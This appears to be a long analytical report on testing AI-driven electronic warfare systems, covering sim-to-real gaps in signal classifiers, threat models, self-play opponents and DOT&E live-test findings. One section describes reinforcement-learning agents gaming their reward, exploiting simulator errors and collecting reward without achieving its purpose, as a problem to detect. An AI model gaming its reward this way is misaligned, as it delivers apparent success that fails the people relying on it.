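Modulation classification is closer to the work of a cognitive EW receiver. The software has to identify how a transmitter encodes data in its signal, working directly from I/Q samples. With funding from the French defence innovation agency, *CorteXforge* (Joly, Cardoso and Gorce, 2026) tested one neural network on both simulated and real communications signals.

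Researchers trained a neural network on RadioML2018.01A, a widely used synthetic data set with 24 types of modulation. They then recorded nearly three million samples of the same 24 types in a shielded room, using each of four software-defined radios in turn as the receiver. The network labelled 61.4% of the synthetic test signals correctly but only 23.2% of the real ones. Random guessing would score about 4%. By the distribution-shift bound in the previous section, this rise of 38 percentage points in the error rate means the two sets of signals are at least 0.38 apart.

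The 61.4% average includes signals buried in noise. On strong synthetic signals, the network scored above 90%. On the real recordings, accuracy did not improve steadily as the signals became stronger, and the network assigned many different modulations to the same few labels, so noise alone cannot explain the loss. Joly and colleagues list effects that the real equipment adds, such as inaccurate oscillators, unstable phase, non-linear amplifiers and residual reflections in the room, but they did not test these effects separately. Some of the loss may also come from differences between the two data sets in settings such as symbol rate.

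Even these test conditions were easier than the real world, because all the radios stood still in one room that kept out signals from almost all other transmitters. The result covers only the move from synthetic data to a controlled laboratory. Moving from there to open spectrum could reduce performance further.

*Sub-6 GHz Over-the-Air AMC via Curriculum Fine-Tuned CNN-Transformers* (Safak, Demirel and colleagues, 2026) gives electronic warfare as a motivation and reports scores of 91.8% to 93.7% on real signals for a classifier of 32 signal types. This test was much easier than moving from simulated to real signals. The original training signals came from real radios at 915 MHz that shared a clock through a cable. The researchers then removed the cable, moved to 4 GHz and retrained part of the network at five distances between 25 and 75 cm. They tested each version at the distance where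 they had just retrained it.

At two of these distances, Safak and colleagues slightly misaligned the antennas to imitate a moving aircraft or jammer. The network scored higher there than with good alignment. They warn against reading this as robustness, because they had trained on the misaligned links last, after the network had already adapted to the others.

A faulty test oracle also made their classifier look worse than it was. Two of the 32 labels, QPSK and 4-QAM, name the same pattern of four signal states. At 25 cm, the network labelled 4,282 of 6,000 QPSK samples as 4-QAM, and the test counted every one as an error.

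### How a learning agent exploits a simulator's errors

A classifier only picks up the errors in its training signals, whereas reinforcement learning steers an agent towards any error that raises its score.

In a hypothetical case, a jammer can choose among 100 techniques. The simulator predicts the success rates of 99 of them perfectly, and the best of these works 70% of the time. The last technique really works 10% of the time, but a fault in the simulated radar makes it succeed in 95% of runs. The simulator's average error across all the techniques is less than one percentage point, so it might well pass a general validation. An agent trained in the simulator will still settle on the last technique, which will succeed 95% of the time in simulation but only 10% in the field, where the best technique would have succeeded 70% of the time.

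The most detailed recent discussion of this problem is about defending computer networks, so it is only an analogy for EW. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, industry and government, and its findings are expert judgement rather than measurements. In the usual set-up, an agent protects a simulated network by scanning, isolating or restoring computers. It might lose two points when an attacker takes over a computer and one point when it restores one.

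The specialists describe several ways in which such an agent can do well for the wrong reasons:

- It relies on quirks of a crude simulator, and then behaves badly and unpredictably on a real network.
- It receives what they call "magic" observations, such as a list of the machines an attacker controls, which no real monitoring tool could supply.
- It trains against an attacker with one fixed strategy and learns to beat only that strategy.
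- It collects reward without achieving the purpose behind it, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if restoring an office computer earns as much as restoring a vital server, the agent has no reason to put the server first.

Each of these probably has a counterpart in jamming. For example, the academic simulator RFRL Gym directly scores each jamming attempt, which gives the agent information that no real jammer receives.

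Hicks and colleagues also argue that a more realistic simulator cannot close the whole gap, because engineers still have to translate the problem into observations, actions, rewards and time steps, and can make mistakes in each. For example, many cyber simulators make attacker and defender take turns, although real ones act at the same time. A jamming simulator that made the radar and the jammer alternate would have the same fault, however accurately it modelled propagation.

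They recommend building observations from the output of real monitoring tools, checking simple simulators against high-fidelity emulation, and measuring success separately from the reward. In the jamming example, engineers could run the technique the agent chooses most often on real equipment, where the fault would show almost at once. Testing techniques in random order would take about 50 tests on average to reach the faulty one.

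Hicks and colleagues mention a British defence research programme that had some success moving a cyber agent from a simulator to a system built from virtual machines and hardware, after considerable engineering to deal with sim-to-real problems.

### Calibration and randomised settings

Calibration means adjusting a simulator until its output matches measurements. Saribekyan and colleagues calibrated a simulator for 166 base stations in Rome by varying each antenna's position, height, direction and power. In one version they penalised implausible settings, such as an antenna that was not on a building, and in the other they let the optimiser choose anything within broad limits.

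The free version matched the measured signal strengths slightly better, with a typical error of 42.5 decibels against 44.2, but it placed 61% of the antennas at the maximum height of 40 m, which is unlikely to be their real height. Even with the penalties, about two-thirds of the antennas in the realistic version ended up off the buildings. Saribekyan and colleagues conclude that the settings compensate for other errors in the simulator and are poor evidence about the real antennas. This limits how useful calibration is in conditions without measurements, because the other errors may change there while the compensation stays the same.

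Engineers who randomise simulation parameters vary whatever they are unsure of and hope that reality falls within the range. The same study partly tests this idea. The researchers simulated 53 districts of Rome, each with 15 invented base stations, and drew the antennas' power and direction at random from the calibrated values. In the free version they drew the antennas' heights the same way, and in the realistic version they placed the antennas a few metres above the roofs.

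The table gives the average positioning error on real measurements. Every model finished its training on the same real data, and all but the first trained on simulated data beforehand. The researchers chose the training settings separately for each column.

| Simulated data used first | Known streets | Unseen streets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 124 m | 269 m |
| Measured area, realistic antennas | 60 m | 250 m |
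| Measured area, free antennas | 42 m | 275 m |
| City-wide, realistic antennas | 51 m | 335 m |
| City-wide, free antennas | 38 m | 262 m |
| City-wide, realistic antennas, rescaled signals | 56 m | 199 m |

All the simulated data improved the model on known streets. On unseen streets, only the rescaled data improved it by more than the margin of error, and the same data without rescaling made it significantly worse. The random settings had produced plenty of variety, but the simulated signal strengths still followed a different distribution from the real ones. Rescaling partly corrected this by normalising the simulated signals with their own average and spread instead of those of the real data.

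This remedy takes little effort, but the evidence for it comes from one experiment and depends on how the researchers tuned the models. When they chose the settings that worked best on known streets, rescaling improved the result on unseen streets by only 14 m, within the margin of error. With those settings, the two simulations of the measured area improved it by 54 and 77 m. An EW developer would also have to choose settings, but without recordings of the conditions in which the system will operate, and could easily tune it for the wrong conditions.

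### Added physical effects

Engineers can also add missing effects to the simulation. In the Wi-Fi experiment, scaling the amplitudes by the measured power change to account for the receiver's gain control raised the detection score from 0.522 to 0.826, about two-thirds of the way to the score for real recordings. But the engineers first had to identify gain control as the cause of most of the loss, and the scaling factors came from recordings of real jamming.

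More detailed modelling of the surroundings helped in a civil experiment with indoor radar. *RadarTwin* (2026) describes a neural network that trained only on simulated radar echoes and then converted real echoes into features for a simple classifier, which had to tell 12 objects apart. The classifier scored 89.7% without any simulated training, 90.1% with training data from an older, less detailed simulator, and 95.3% with data from RadarTwin, which models the material of each surface. Almost all the benefit came from the extra detail. The comparison may somewhat overstate RadarTwin's advantage, because its developers had to adapt the older simulator to a task it was not designed for.

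RadarTwin's result seems to conflict with the one from Rome, where more plausible antennas brought no consistent improvement. The difference may be because surface materials directly shape the echoes that distinguish one object from another, while the plausible antennas in Rome did not correct a huge error in signal strength.

### Fine-tuning on a little real data

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a small set of real examples. Manukyan and colleagues tested their positioning model in Oslo, a city that was not in its training data, and fine-tuning on local data reduced its error from 132 m to 62 m.

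Joly and colleagues trained a modulation classifier on synthetic signals, then fine-tuned it on between 0.1% and 100% of the real training recordings. They compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same recordings, and tested both on a receiver that had supplied none of them. The classifier with synthetic training did at least as well at every amount of real data, and its advantage was greatest when real data were scarce. The smallest set contained roughly 1,900 samples, if the four receivers recorded about equal shares.

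Engineers can save computing power in equipment that has to adapt in the field by freezing the network's early layers and retraining the rest. Safak and colleagues averaged 92.7% with this method and 93.1% when they retrained the whole network. They had expected that the early layers, which extract basic features of the signal, would not need to change for a new radio link. The difference is small, but their links were less than a metre long, and a bigger change in conditions might affect the basic features more.

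Fine-tuning usually needs labels, which are hard to obtain for intercepted signals. *Signal Classification Recovery Across Domains Using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Ali, Li and Zhang, 2025) tests five methods that use labelled simulated signals and unlabelled real ones. One method trains a second network to distinguish real from simulated signals using the classifier's internal features, and changes those features until the network can't. The classifier then has to rely on properties that both kinds of signal share. The paper reports consistent and substantial gains over a model without adaptation, with the best results from two of the other methods.

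The test covered only four modulation types, and the same four appeared in both sets. An EW receiver will also record signals the simulator never produced. A method that makes real signals resemble simulated ones could then misclassify an unknown radar as a familiar type, which is the most important error for a cognitive receiver to avoid.

Models trained on real signals can also lose accuracy in a new location. *Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025* (2026) evaluates machine-learning models on recordings of real satellite-navigation jamming. The models did well in the area where their training data was recorded, but their performance dropped sharply in another. The paper attributes this to changes in the surroundings, jamming waveforms, receiver settings and propagation. *Evaluation of (Un-)Supervised Machine Learning Methods for GNSS Interference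 Classification* (2025) describes a similar shift between recordings from controlled sites and from German motorways, due partly to different sampling rates and image sizes. Engineers can standardise sampling rates and image sizes before training, but they have much less control over terrain and waveforms. A classifier fine-tuned on one test range may therefore lose accuracy on the next, and engineers can seldom record signals in an opponent's territory beforehand.

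## Can a simulator represent an adversary that hides or changes its behaviour?

The errors in the previous section were unintentional and came from buildings, amplifiers, receivers and faulty data. In electronic warfare, an opponent chooses what to transmit and has good reason to make the other side's simulator wrong. Haigh distinguishes cognitive EW, which has to cope with adversaries, from cognitive radios and radars, which have to cope with adverse conditions.

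Testers can be ignorant of an opponent's radar in three ways:

- They know the radar but model it imprecisely, for example with a slightly wrong antenna pattern.
- The radar has modes that its operators save for war, known as wartime reserve modes, so testers have no recordings of them.
- The operators adapt to the system under test after seeing how it behaves.

Better physics helps mainly when a model is imprecise. In the propagation formula given earlier, the received signal depends on the antenna, the distance, the relative speed and the transmitted signal, s(t). Engineers can improve every part of this calculation except s(t), which they have to supply. If the opponent has hidden its waveform, the s(t) they supply will be wrong, and so will the calculated received signal, even if the propagation model is perfect.

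When the opponent adapts, s(t) also depends on what the system under test has just done and on the opponent's secret decision rules. Tests on an open-air range cannot reveal those rules, because the crews operating the surrogate radars follow their own side's best guess about them.

Physics limits what a hidden mode can do. A radar's echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a radar needs 16 times the energy to detect the same aircraft twice as far away, other things being equal. An antenna's size and shape also restrict the frequencies it can use well. Analysts can use these limits to rule out some imagined modes, but many remain possible.

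### The shortage of threat models

Validated models are scarce even for threats that intelligence agencies know about. As mentioned earlier, DOT&E (2026) warned in the annual report it sent to Congress in March that opponents develop weapons faster than validated models of them appear. It added that recent shipboard EW programmes had only two threat models validated by the intelligence community to use in operational tests. The Navy still needs validated models of anti-ship missiles and of the radars on the platforms that launch them. This finding covers shipboard EW in general, and DOT&E does not say whether any of the programmes used AI.

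More simulated runs cannot make up for missing threats. Suppose a ship's system defeats both modelled threats in all 10,000 runs. This is strong evidence about those two threats, but they are still a sample of only two. Even if testers had drawn them at random from all relevant threats, the formula for a clean record would give a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/2), or about 78%, on the share of threats that could beat the system. The choice is probably not random, since analysts can most easily model the threats they know best.

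Other EW tests have more threat models and equipment to draw on. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)* describes a joint team of DOT&E and the Defense Intelligence Agency that supplies threat models and obtains foreign equipment for tests. In fiscal 2025 the team delivered 10 radio-frequency threat models and more than 50 high-fidelity, closed-loop models for EW testing. DOT&E reported the same numbers for fiscal 2024, so the two years' totals may overlap.

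Models of opponents that themselves use AI are at an earlier stage. DOT&E's fiscal 2023 report says work had begun on building them to test AI-driven EW systems, and the team was still developing them in fiscal 2025. By then it had researched 38 projects on AI-enabled EW, written 19 reports and distributed a compendium to testers and intelligence staff. DOT&E gives no results from tests against the new models.

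*Simulating the Skies* (Grimes, Green and colleagues, 2025), a paper about the related technology of air-defence sensors, explains part of the delay. In its account, engineers usually define a threat from intelligence, build a model, calibrate it with flight data and take it through an accreditation process that often lasts months. An opponent can alter a drone in weeks, so the model may be obsolete before it is finished. Grimes and colleagues work for a contractor that offers a faster method, but their point about timing is plausible. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, also recommended moving to continuous testing and threat assessment for weapons in general.

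### Invented threats

If testers lack a model of the real threat, they can invent one, as the waveform generator in Zurn and Arndt's design does.

Grimes and colleagues propose using AI to fill gaps in threat data. They would hide part of the radar reflection data for common drones and train a network to infer the rest, so that it can later complete a partial profile of a new drone. This assumes the new drone resembles the common ones in relevant ways. A drone with a deliberately unusual shape would violate that assumption, and the network might still produce a believable profile.

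They also ran a simulated scenario with many parameter settings and trained a network to infer the settings from the results. Given a real test flight, the network produced settings that recreated what happened, but they published no error figure for this. The experiment in Rome also showed that settings that describe the equipment incorrectly can still reproduce measurements, so matching one flight is weak evidence that the same settings will match the next.

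Grimes and colleagues suggest using a second AI in testing to vary the threat's speed, altitude and other characteristics and find conditions the defence cannot handle. They report no results for this method, which would resemble the adaptive searches described earlier.

Varying a simulator's settings widely protects only against errors in the variables that its designers have listed. Testers could vary a radar's frequency, pulse width and pulse interval over enormous ranges and still never represent a radar whose transmitter and receiver are in different places. Such a radar's pulses may look ordinary, but an aircraft that locates the transmitter will not know where the receiver is.

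### Opponents that learn by self-play

In self-play, two learning programs compete, and each faces a harder opponent as the other improves. Designers do not have to script the opponent's tactics, but they still write the rules of the game.

For example, a simple receiver can listen to only one of two bands, A or B, at a time, and detects a radar only if it is listening to the band the radar is using. In the simulator, a scripted radar uses A 80% of the time, so a scheduler that learns from this script will always listen to A. If the real radar's operators notice, they will move to B. In self-play, the best available schedule is to choose between A and B at random with equal probability. The table shows how often each schedule detects the radar.

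| Schedule | Scripted radar | Radar that adapts within A and B | Radar that uses a hidden band C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| A or B at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The random schedule scores lower against the script, but no opponent limited to bands A and B can reduce its score below 50%. Both schedules are useless against band C. Self-play can therefore prepare a system for an opponent that adapts within the rules, but not for options the designers left out.

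In this example, testers can forecast the random scheduler's long-run detection rate, but neither they nor an opponent can forecast its next choice. The always-A schedule is much easier for both sides to predict.

Even within the rules, self-play may not find the best schedule. The receiver may learn to favour A, the radar may move to B, the receiver may follow, and the cycle may repeat indefinitely. Training against a mixture of earlier opponents can reduce this problem.

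### An electronic warfare game

*Achieving Intelligent Behavior in Multi-Domain Electromagnetic Warfare Environments Through Neural Network-Informed Search* (Ganger and Leal, 2022) applied self-play to a simple EW game, with the aim of creating more realistic opponents for training simulations and for testing technology. Ganger and Leal both worked for the defence contractor General Dynamics Mission Systems, which funded the research.

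Two players, Red and Blue, control units on a small grid. The units can move, and can transmit, receive or jam on three radio bands. The player who delivers more points of "intel" to a target unit wins. Red starts with half a point to prevent ties. Each unit starts with 30 health points, loses them by moving or using its radio, and cannot act once it has none left.

The agents learned with AlphaZero, a method that Google DeepMind developed for board games:

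1. Before each move, the agent searches ahead through possible moves and replies. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win.
2. After 100 games, training adjusts the network so that its suggestions and estimates better match the moves and results in recent games.
3. The new version plays ten games against the best earlier version and replaces it if it wins more than 60%.

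Ganger and Leal repeated this cycle 500 times for each of three separate agents. Each agent earned a reward only for winning, not for particular tactics or the size of the victory.

The agents still found tactics that required several steps. In the more complex scenario, an aircraft started with two points and an operations centre with five. The points had to reach an underwater vehicle that could receive only on band 3, but the centre could transmit only on bands 1 and 2. A scripted opponent delivered only the aircraft's two points. The trained agents learned to deliver the centre's points too, by relaying them through the aircraft. In a simpler scenario, they learned to mislead the opposing jammer about which band they would use.

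At first the agents lost almost every game against the script, although by the end they won nearly all. In the final comparison, each pair of players met in ten games with each assignment of sides:

| Match | Result |
|---|---|
| All three agents against the script | Agents won all 60 games |
| Agents 1 and 2 against Agent 3 | Agents 1 and 2 won all 40 games |
| Agent 1 against Agent 2 | Red won all 20 games |

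Agent 3 matched the other agents' record against the script but lost every game it played against those agents. A test against the script alone would have missed this weakness. Ganger and Leal caution that beating their weak script does not show that an agent has a strong strategy. The evidence may be weaker than the number of games suggests, because each set of ten games had the same winner throughout and the games may have been very similar.

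The paper describes the strategies as human-level, but it compares the agents only with the script and with one another. The agents also made apparently pointless moves. In the more complex scenario, for example, Blue opened by having its aircraft transmit on a band the target could not receive. Ganger and Leal think the agent had no reason to avoid this, because the move did not change who would win. A reward based on the score difference might prevent such moves, but it would also produce an opponent that tries to maximise its margin rather than just win.

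Both players could see the entire state of the game, so neither had to discover what the other was doing, which is much of the task in real EW. The two players' networks also shared all their weights except those in the last layer, which may have given them similar blind spots. The game had only three bands, so neither player could learn to use a fourth. The experiment shows that AI can find useful tactics in an abstract EW game, but it did not test whether practice against such an opponent prepares a system for a real one.

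### Does practice with invented threats carry over?

Haigh points out that a learned model produces a prediction for every input, even inputs absent from its training data. Varied training can improve those predictions, but the model will still produce one where its training is no guide. She recommends combining learning with scientific knowledge, and says such hybrids outperform purely data-driven models when data are scarce or conditions change. Her presentation gives no measurements for EW.

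Testers could measure how well the system handles unfamiliar threats by having a separate team invent signals and keep them secret from the developers until the test. A good score would show that the system can handle surprises from people other than its developers, although both teams might share the same assumptions about the enemy.

Historical records would provide a better test because the surprises would come from real opponents. Engineers could train a system only on radars that analysts knew about ten years ago, then test it on those discovered since. However, the records are probably classified, and past radars may be a poor guide to ones designed to defeat learning systems.

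Engineers learn more from a system's failures against invented threats than from its successes. A failure against a threat that an opponent could plausibly build reveals a weakness, even if no one has built that threat yet, while a success shows only that the system can handle that particular threat.

### Recognising an unfamiliar signal

Supporters of simulation can reply that a system does not have to understand every new threat. It may only need to recognise that a signal is unfamiliar and fall back on a safe response.

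*Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* (2025) distinguishes unknown-emitter detection from ordinary identification. An identifier chooses among known transmitters, while an unknown-emitter detector flags signals that match none of them, so that the identifier does not mislabel them. Doing both is called open-set recognition. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025), which deals with drone signals, defines the goal as identifying known signals correctly and reliably rejecting the rest. Testers have to report both results, because a system that rejected every signal would never miss an unknown one but would also fail to identify any known one.

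*Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) describes one method, also for drone signals. A neural network converts each signal into a list of features, z. For each known drone type k, the system calculates the distance between the signal and that type's average, μ_k:

d_k(z) = √[(z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k)]

Σ_k describes how widely the type's known signals spread around their average. A difference counts for less in a direction where those signals vary a lot. The system finds the type nearest to the new signal and labels the signal unknown if its distance is greater than the average for that type's known signals plus three standard deviations. It stores unknown signals so that it can group similar ones.

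If the distances follow a normal distribution, the threshold wrongly rejects about 0.13% of known signals. For other distributions with the same average and standard deviation, it could reject up to 10%. Engineers can measure this error using known signals. The threshold alone does not determine how many unknown signals will fall close enough to a familiar type to pass as members of it. To estimate that number, testers need examples of unknown signals, so the estimate again depends on their assumptions about the opponent.

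The benefit could still be large. In the earlier field example, 5% of encounters involved an unknown radar and the AI failed in all of them, for a total failure rate of 5.1%. Suppose engineers add a detector that flags 90% of unknown radars and 2% of known ones. In 1,000 encounters, it would catch 45 of the 50 unknown radars and raise 19 false alarms. If the fallback always works, the failure rate would drop to about 0.6%. But if unknown radars make up only 0.5% of encounters, more than 80% of the alarms would be false, and crews may start to ignore them.

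Results from one receiver may not apply to another. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026) reports that researchers have tested most open-set methods on the same receiver or under weak changes in conditions. A new receiver's hardware shifts the features, which distorts both the boundaries between known devices and the confidence scores used to reject unknown ones. A threshold that worked in the laboratory may then become unreliable.

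A detector trained only on simulated signals may flag familiar radars as unknown, because real signals differ from simulated ones. Engineers would have to set its threshold with real recordings, preferably from several receivers of the type they intend to field.

The fallback needs its own tests. A radar warning receiver can display an unknown signal's direction and measured properties without naming the radar. A jammer can hand the decision to a person or to conventional software, but the person may have only seconds to decide, and the software's threat library may contain no suitable response. An aircraft facing a missile has no option as safe as stopping, which a car can often do when its software is unsure.

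Testers can check part of the system's response to an unknown signal without knowing what the signal will be. They can force the "unknown" flag at thousands of moments in a simulation and confirm that the system hands over control, stays within its transmission limits and informs the crew. Whether the aircraft then survives depends on the threat, so testing survival still requires a model of the opponent.

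A known radar may react to jamming in a new way without changing its waveform, and a detector that examines only waveforms will miss this. Haigh's design for cognitive EW compares expected effects with observed ones. A large mismatch could trigger the fallback, but only after the system has acted and observed the result.

### Deliberate deception of classifiers

An opponent may also target the classifier itself. Small, deliberately calculated changes to a signal can make a neural network confidently give a wrong answer. Researchers often demonstrate this in software by directly altering the numbers the network receives.

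An opponent cannot fully control how a transmitted signal arrives. The signal reaches the receiver after an uncertain delay, at a different strength and phase, and with added noise. The receiver then filters, amplifies and digitises it. These changes may erase a deception that depends on precise sample values. The opponent also may not know which network the receiver uses or how engineers trained it.

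Other weaknesses may survive transmission. If a network makes the same mistake across a broad range of similar signals, distortion may turn one misleading signal into another. Different networks can also share a weakness, especially if they were trained on similar data, so keeping the network secret gives only partial protection.

*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, a paper on AI classifiers of radar jamming, says that existing deceptions made in software are severely vulnerable to channel distortion. It claims that its own deceptions survive, but it supports this with simulations of the signal path, so its conclusion depends on whether those simulations include the distortions that matter in a real receiver.

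Defenders have the same difficulty. A weakness they find in software may not exist in the field, but they would be unwise to dismiss it just because their simulated channel removes the effect. They can check their own receiver with hardware-in-the-loop tests that carry the signals through cables. These tests include the receiver's real circuits, but not the full path from an opponent's transmitter to the receiver's antenna.

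Open-set recognition may not help much here, since a deceptive signal can stay close to a familiar one. Engineers can train a classifier on known deceptions and retest it, but good results would apply only to those deceptions, and an opponent can keep looking for others after the system enters service.

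## How have these systems performed outside the simulator?

Testers have to try an EW system in the real world to learn how well a simulator predicts its performance. DOT&E has published short unclassified summaries of live tests of conventional equipment, but almost all the public information about AI-driven EW comes from manufacturers. AI agents trained in simulators have also flown real fighter aircraft. This technology is related to AI-driven EW but depends less on an opponent's signals.

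### The F-15's warning and jamming system

The Eagle Passive Active Warning Survivability System (EPAWSS) protects F-15 fighters by detecting, identifying and locating radars, and it can respond with jamming or expendable countermeasures. It is a conventional system that uses a mission data file, a threat library that specialists load in advance. DOT&E's *F-15 Eagle Passive Active Warning Survivability System (EPAWSS)* describes its operational test, which ran from July 2023 to January 2024 and relied on different evidence to assess each function.

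| Function | Main evidence | DOT&E's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Radar warning | Laboratory test with representative background signals | Some areas need improvement |
| Locating radars | Flights over ranges in Florida and Nevada | Some areas need improvement |
| Jamming | Laboratory tests against two closed-loop threat simulators, plus limited flight data | Potentially effective, with inconsistent results |
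| Overall mission | Flights against US fighters playing the enemy | Effective in the conditions the ranges could produce |

DOT&E concluded that EPAWSS was operationally effective in the environment where the Air Force tested it, but that its performance in modern combat was "unknown". The first finding covers only the threats on the test ranges, and DOT&E did not consider those ranges representative of a modern war.

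The flights could not show how well the jamming worked, partly because the threats on the ranges were inadequate. The Air Force also collected no data on how the F-15s would have done without EPAWSS. Suppose the aircraft succeed in 18 of 20 missions with the system on. The jamming adds very little if they would have succeeded in 17 with it off, but it is vital if they would have succeeded in only eight. DOT&E recommended collecting the missing comparison data in later tests on the F-15EX, the newest version of the aircraft.

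The inconsistency between ground and flight results is a rare public sign of a sim-to-real gap in military EW. DOT&E does not publish the size of the inconsistency or say whether EPAWSS did better in the laboratory or in the air. The laboratory simulators or the range emitters may have misrepresented the threats, or the equipment may have behaved differently once installed on an aircraft. Without more detail, readers can't tell whether laboratory or flight tests were the better guide to combat.

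The manufacturer's account was more favourable. BAE Systems' *Eagle Passive Active Warning Survivability System for F-15 aircraft completes operational testing* (2024) claims that the operational test validated "game-changing capabilities". It was published in April, three months before DOT&E issued its classified report. DefenseMirror's *BAE Systems' Passive Active Warning System for F-15 Aircraft Completes Operational Testing* adds that EPAWSS responded quickly to previously unknown threats in Northern Edge, a large military exercise in 2023. This may well be true, but a fast response is not necessarily effective, and an exercise threat that was new to the equipment may still have been simpler than a modern enemy radar.

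DOT&E also found that the software for assembling mission data files was hard to use and too slow for the Air Force's latest requirements. The squadron that programs the files had reported 20 deficiencies in the software. These problems affect any comparison with AI, because a library system's performance depends on how quickly people can update the library.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared 'Effective'* gives a second reason why the test left so many questions unanswered. The Air Force does not want to reveal everything EPAWSS can do on an outdoor range, where an opponent might observe it. Better range equipment would not change that. In early 2025 the Air Force approved full-rate production anyway and awarded Boeing a $615.8 million contract to install the system.

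### The Next Generation Jammer

The Next Generation Jammer Mid-Band, also a conventional EW system, consists of two pods under the wings of a Navy EA-18G aircraft and will eventually replace the ALQ-99 jammer. The Navy certified it as ready for operational testing in April 2023, but DOT&E refused to let the test begin because the system was too immature. DOT&E's fiscal 2023 report, *Next Generation Jammer Mid-Band (NGJ-MB)*, also mentions unreliable hardware and a lack of validated or accredited digital models.

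The operational test began in July 2024, and the Navy deployed the jammer with a squadron that same month, before the test was complete. According to DOT&E's *Next Generation Jammer Mid-Band (NGJ-MB)* for fiscal 2024, the deployed pods had an earlier version of the software than the one tested. The results therefore did not directly apply to the version the first crews were using, and the Navy had to schedule further tests of that version.

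The jammer programme supplemented its flights with simulations run in June and July 2024, but expected to finish validating and accrediting the models only in early 2025. DOT&E planned to use the results after accreditation. The DoD manual that took effect in December 2024 normally requires validation and accreditation before the simulations are run.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that the new jammer performed as well as the ALQ-99, and sometimes better, against the threats on the open-air ranges. DOT&E nevertheless judged it unsuitable for operational missions at that time, mainly because it was unreliable. By then the Navy had deployed it to five squadrons.

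This test had the baseline that the EPAWSS flights lacked, but its result is still only relative. The new jammer would have performed "as well as" the old one whether both worked well against an old radar or both failed against a modern one. The programme's simulations extended the assessment beyond what the ranges could offer, but DOT&E put its full assessment of effectiveness in a classified report, so the public cannot tell how closely the simulations matched the flights or what they predicted for more advanced threats.

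### What open-air ranges lack

DOT&E reports similar limits for other conventional EW systems. Its *EA-37B Compass Call Rehost* describes a jamming aircraft that spent 25 weeks in ground and anechoic-chamber tests and 40 weeks in flight tests. Most of the testing was against less advanced threats. DOT&E considered the testing adequate only for a baseline assessment and attributed the limitation to simulations, laboratories and ranges throughout the department.

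Bad weather and problems with the ship prevented a Navy test of shipboard EW equipment from taking place in fiscal 2025. DOT&E says that several of the most demanding threats were also unavailable for testing.

The most important shortages for EW concern four things:

- **Emitters.** The ranges need more radars and jammers, of more types, to create a realistic density of signals. They also need high-fidelity emulators that engineers can quickly reprogram.
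- **Enemy aircraft.** To represent modern fighters, the aircraft that play the enemy need electronically scanned radars working together with digital jammers. They also need infrared sensors and data links.
- **Airspace.** Both US weapons and the threats they face can operate over greater distances than the ranges allow.
- **Measurements.** Testers need consistent records of where everything was and what it was doing, or they cannot reconstruct what happened.

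Density matters because a receiver that works well with a few radars may fail with many. Suppose every radar pulse lasts 10 microseconds and other pulses arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, all within the receiver's band. A pulse overlaps any other that starts less than 10 microseconds before or after it, so the probability that it overlaps at least one is:

P = 1 − e^(−2λτ)

Here τ is the pulse length. With 10,000 background pulses a second, about 18% of pulses overlap another, and with 100,000, about 86% do. Passing every test in the first environment may not show how a receiver would handle the second.

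The reach of new weapons creates a similar difficulty. FlightGlobal reports that a new missile for attacking radars flies too far for most test facilities, so meaningful trials require several ranges to work together. In fiscal 2025, one of its three tests against simulated air defences succeeded. The missile is not an AI-driven EW system, but its three tests show how few live trials such a programme may have.

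DOT&E wants the services to improve methods that insert virtual threats into live tests. An aircraft could then make a real flight while computers simulate radars that the range lacks. The method is suitable for testing crews, but it cannot test a waveform recogniser if the virtual threat enters the system after the receiver.

Live tests use real radio waves, weather and aircraft, but the opponent is a surrogate, and often an outdated one. A simulation with many signals may represent a future battle better in some respects than a range with few, even if each signal is less realistic. When simulation and range results disagree, that is a reason to look for the cause, since the range result may be the wrong one.

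### An AI identifies emitters on an F-35

Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in February that it had flown an AI model on an F-35 to identify sources of radio signals. The company describes the work, called Project Overwatch, as the first in-flight use of a tactical AI model to put an independent identification on the pilot's display. The model was used for decision support. Lockheed Martin says it resolved ambiguities about which emitter was which and helped the pilot decide faster.

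After the flight, engineers used an automated tool to label new emitters. They retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next flight. Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026) describes the Air Force's current process, in which aircraft record unfamiliar signals and send them to analysts in Florida, who return updated mission data files. This can take months for older aircraft but only hours for a growing number of others, so the advantage of retraining in minutes depends on the aircraft used for comparison.

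If the automated tool mislabels a new radar, the model will quickly learn the mistake during retraining. Engineers also have to check that the retrained model still recognises the old emitters. Lockheed Martin does not say how long these checks took, or whether anyone outside the company did them.

Breaking Defense found the announcement "sparse on details" and confirmed that Lockheed Martin had paid for the project itself, without a specific Air Force contract. The company published no accuracy or error rate. Other figures that a reader would need to judge the flight are also missing:

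- the number of emitters, and how many of them were new to the model
- how often the F-35's existing software identified the same emitters correctly
- how often the model was wrong while expressing high confidence
- the model's score on simulated signals before the flight
- its score on familiar emitters after retraining

The fourth figure would have let readers measure the sim-to-real gap directly, but Lockheed Martin does not say how much of the training data came from simulation. Even a perfect flight might have been weak evidence. If the model had correctly identified 20 independently chosen emitters, for example, its true error rate could still have been as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

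The Aviationist's *F-35 Tested with AI-Enhanced Combat Identification Capability* (2026) notes that the nearby Nevada range has real air-defence systems and equipment that imitates many others. This made it a sensible place for the flight. The range is also one of the two where the Air Force tested EPAWSS and where DOT&E found the threats inadequate for assessing jamming. Those shortcomings may matter less for identification, since an emulator can sometimes copy a waveform without copying the radar's reactions. But no public account lists the emitters active during the F-35 flight.

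### Drones that respond to radio threats

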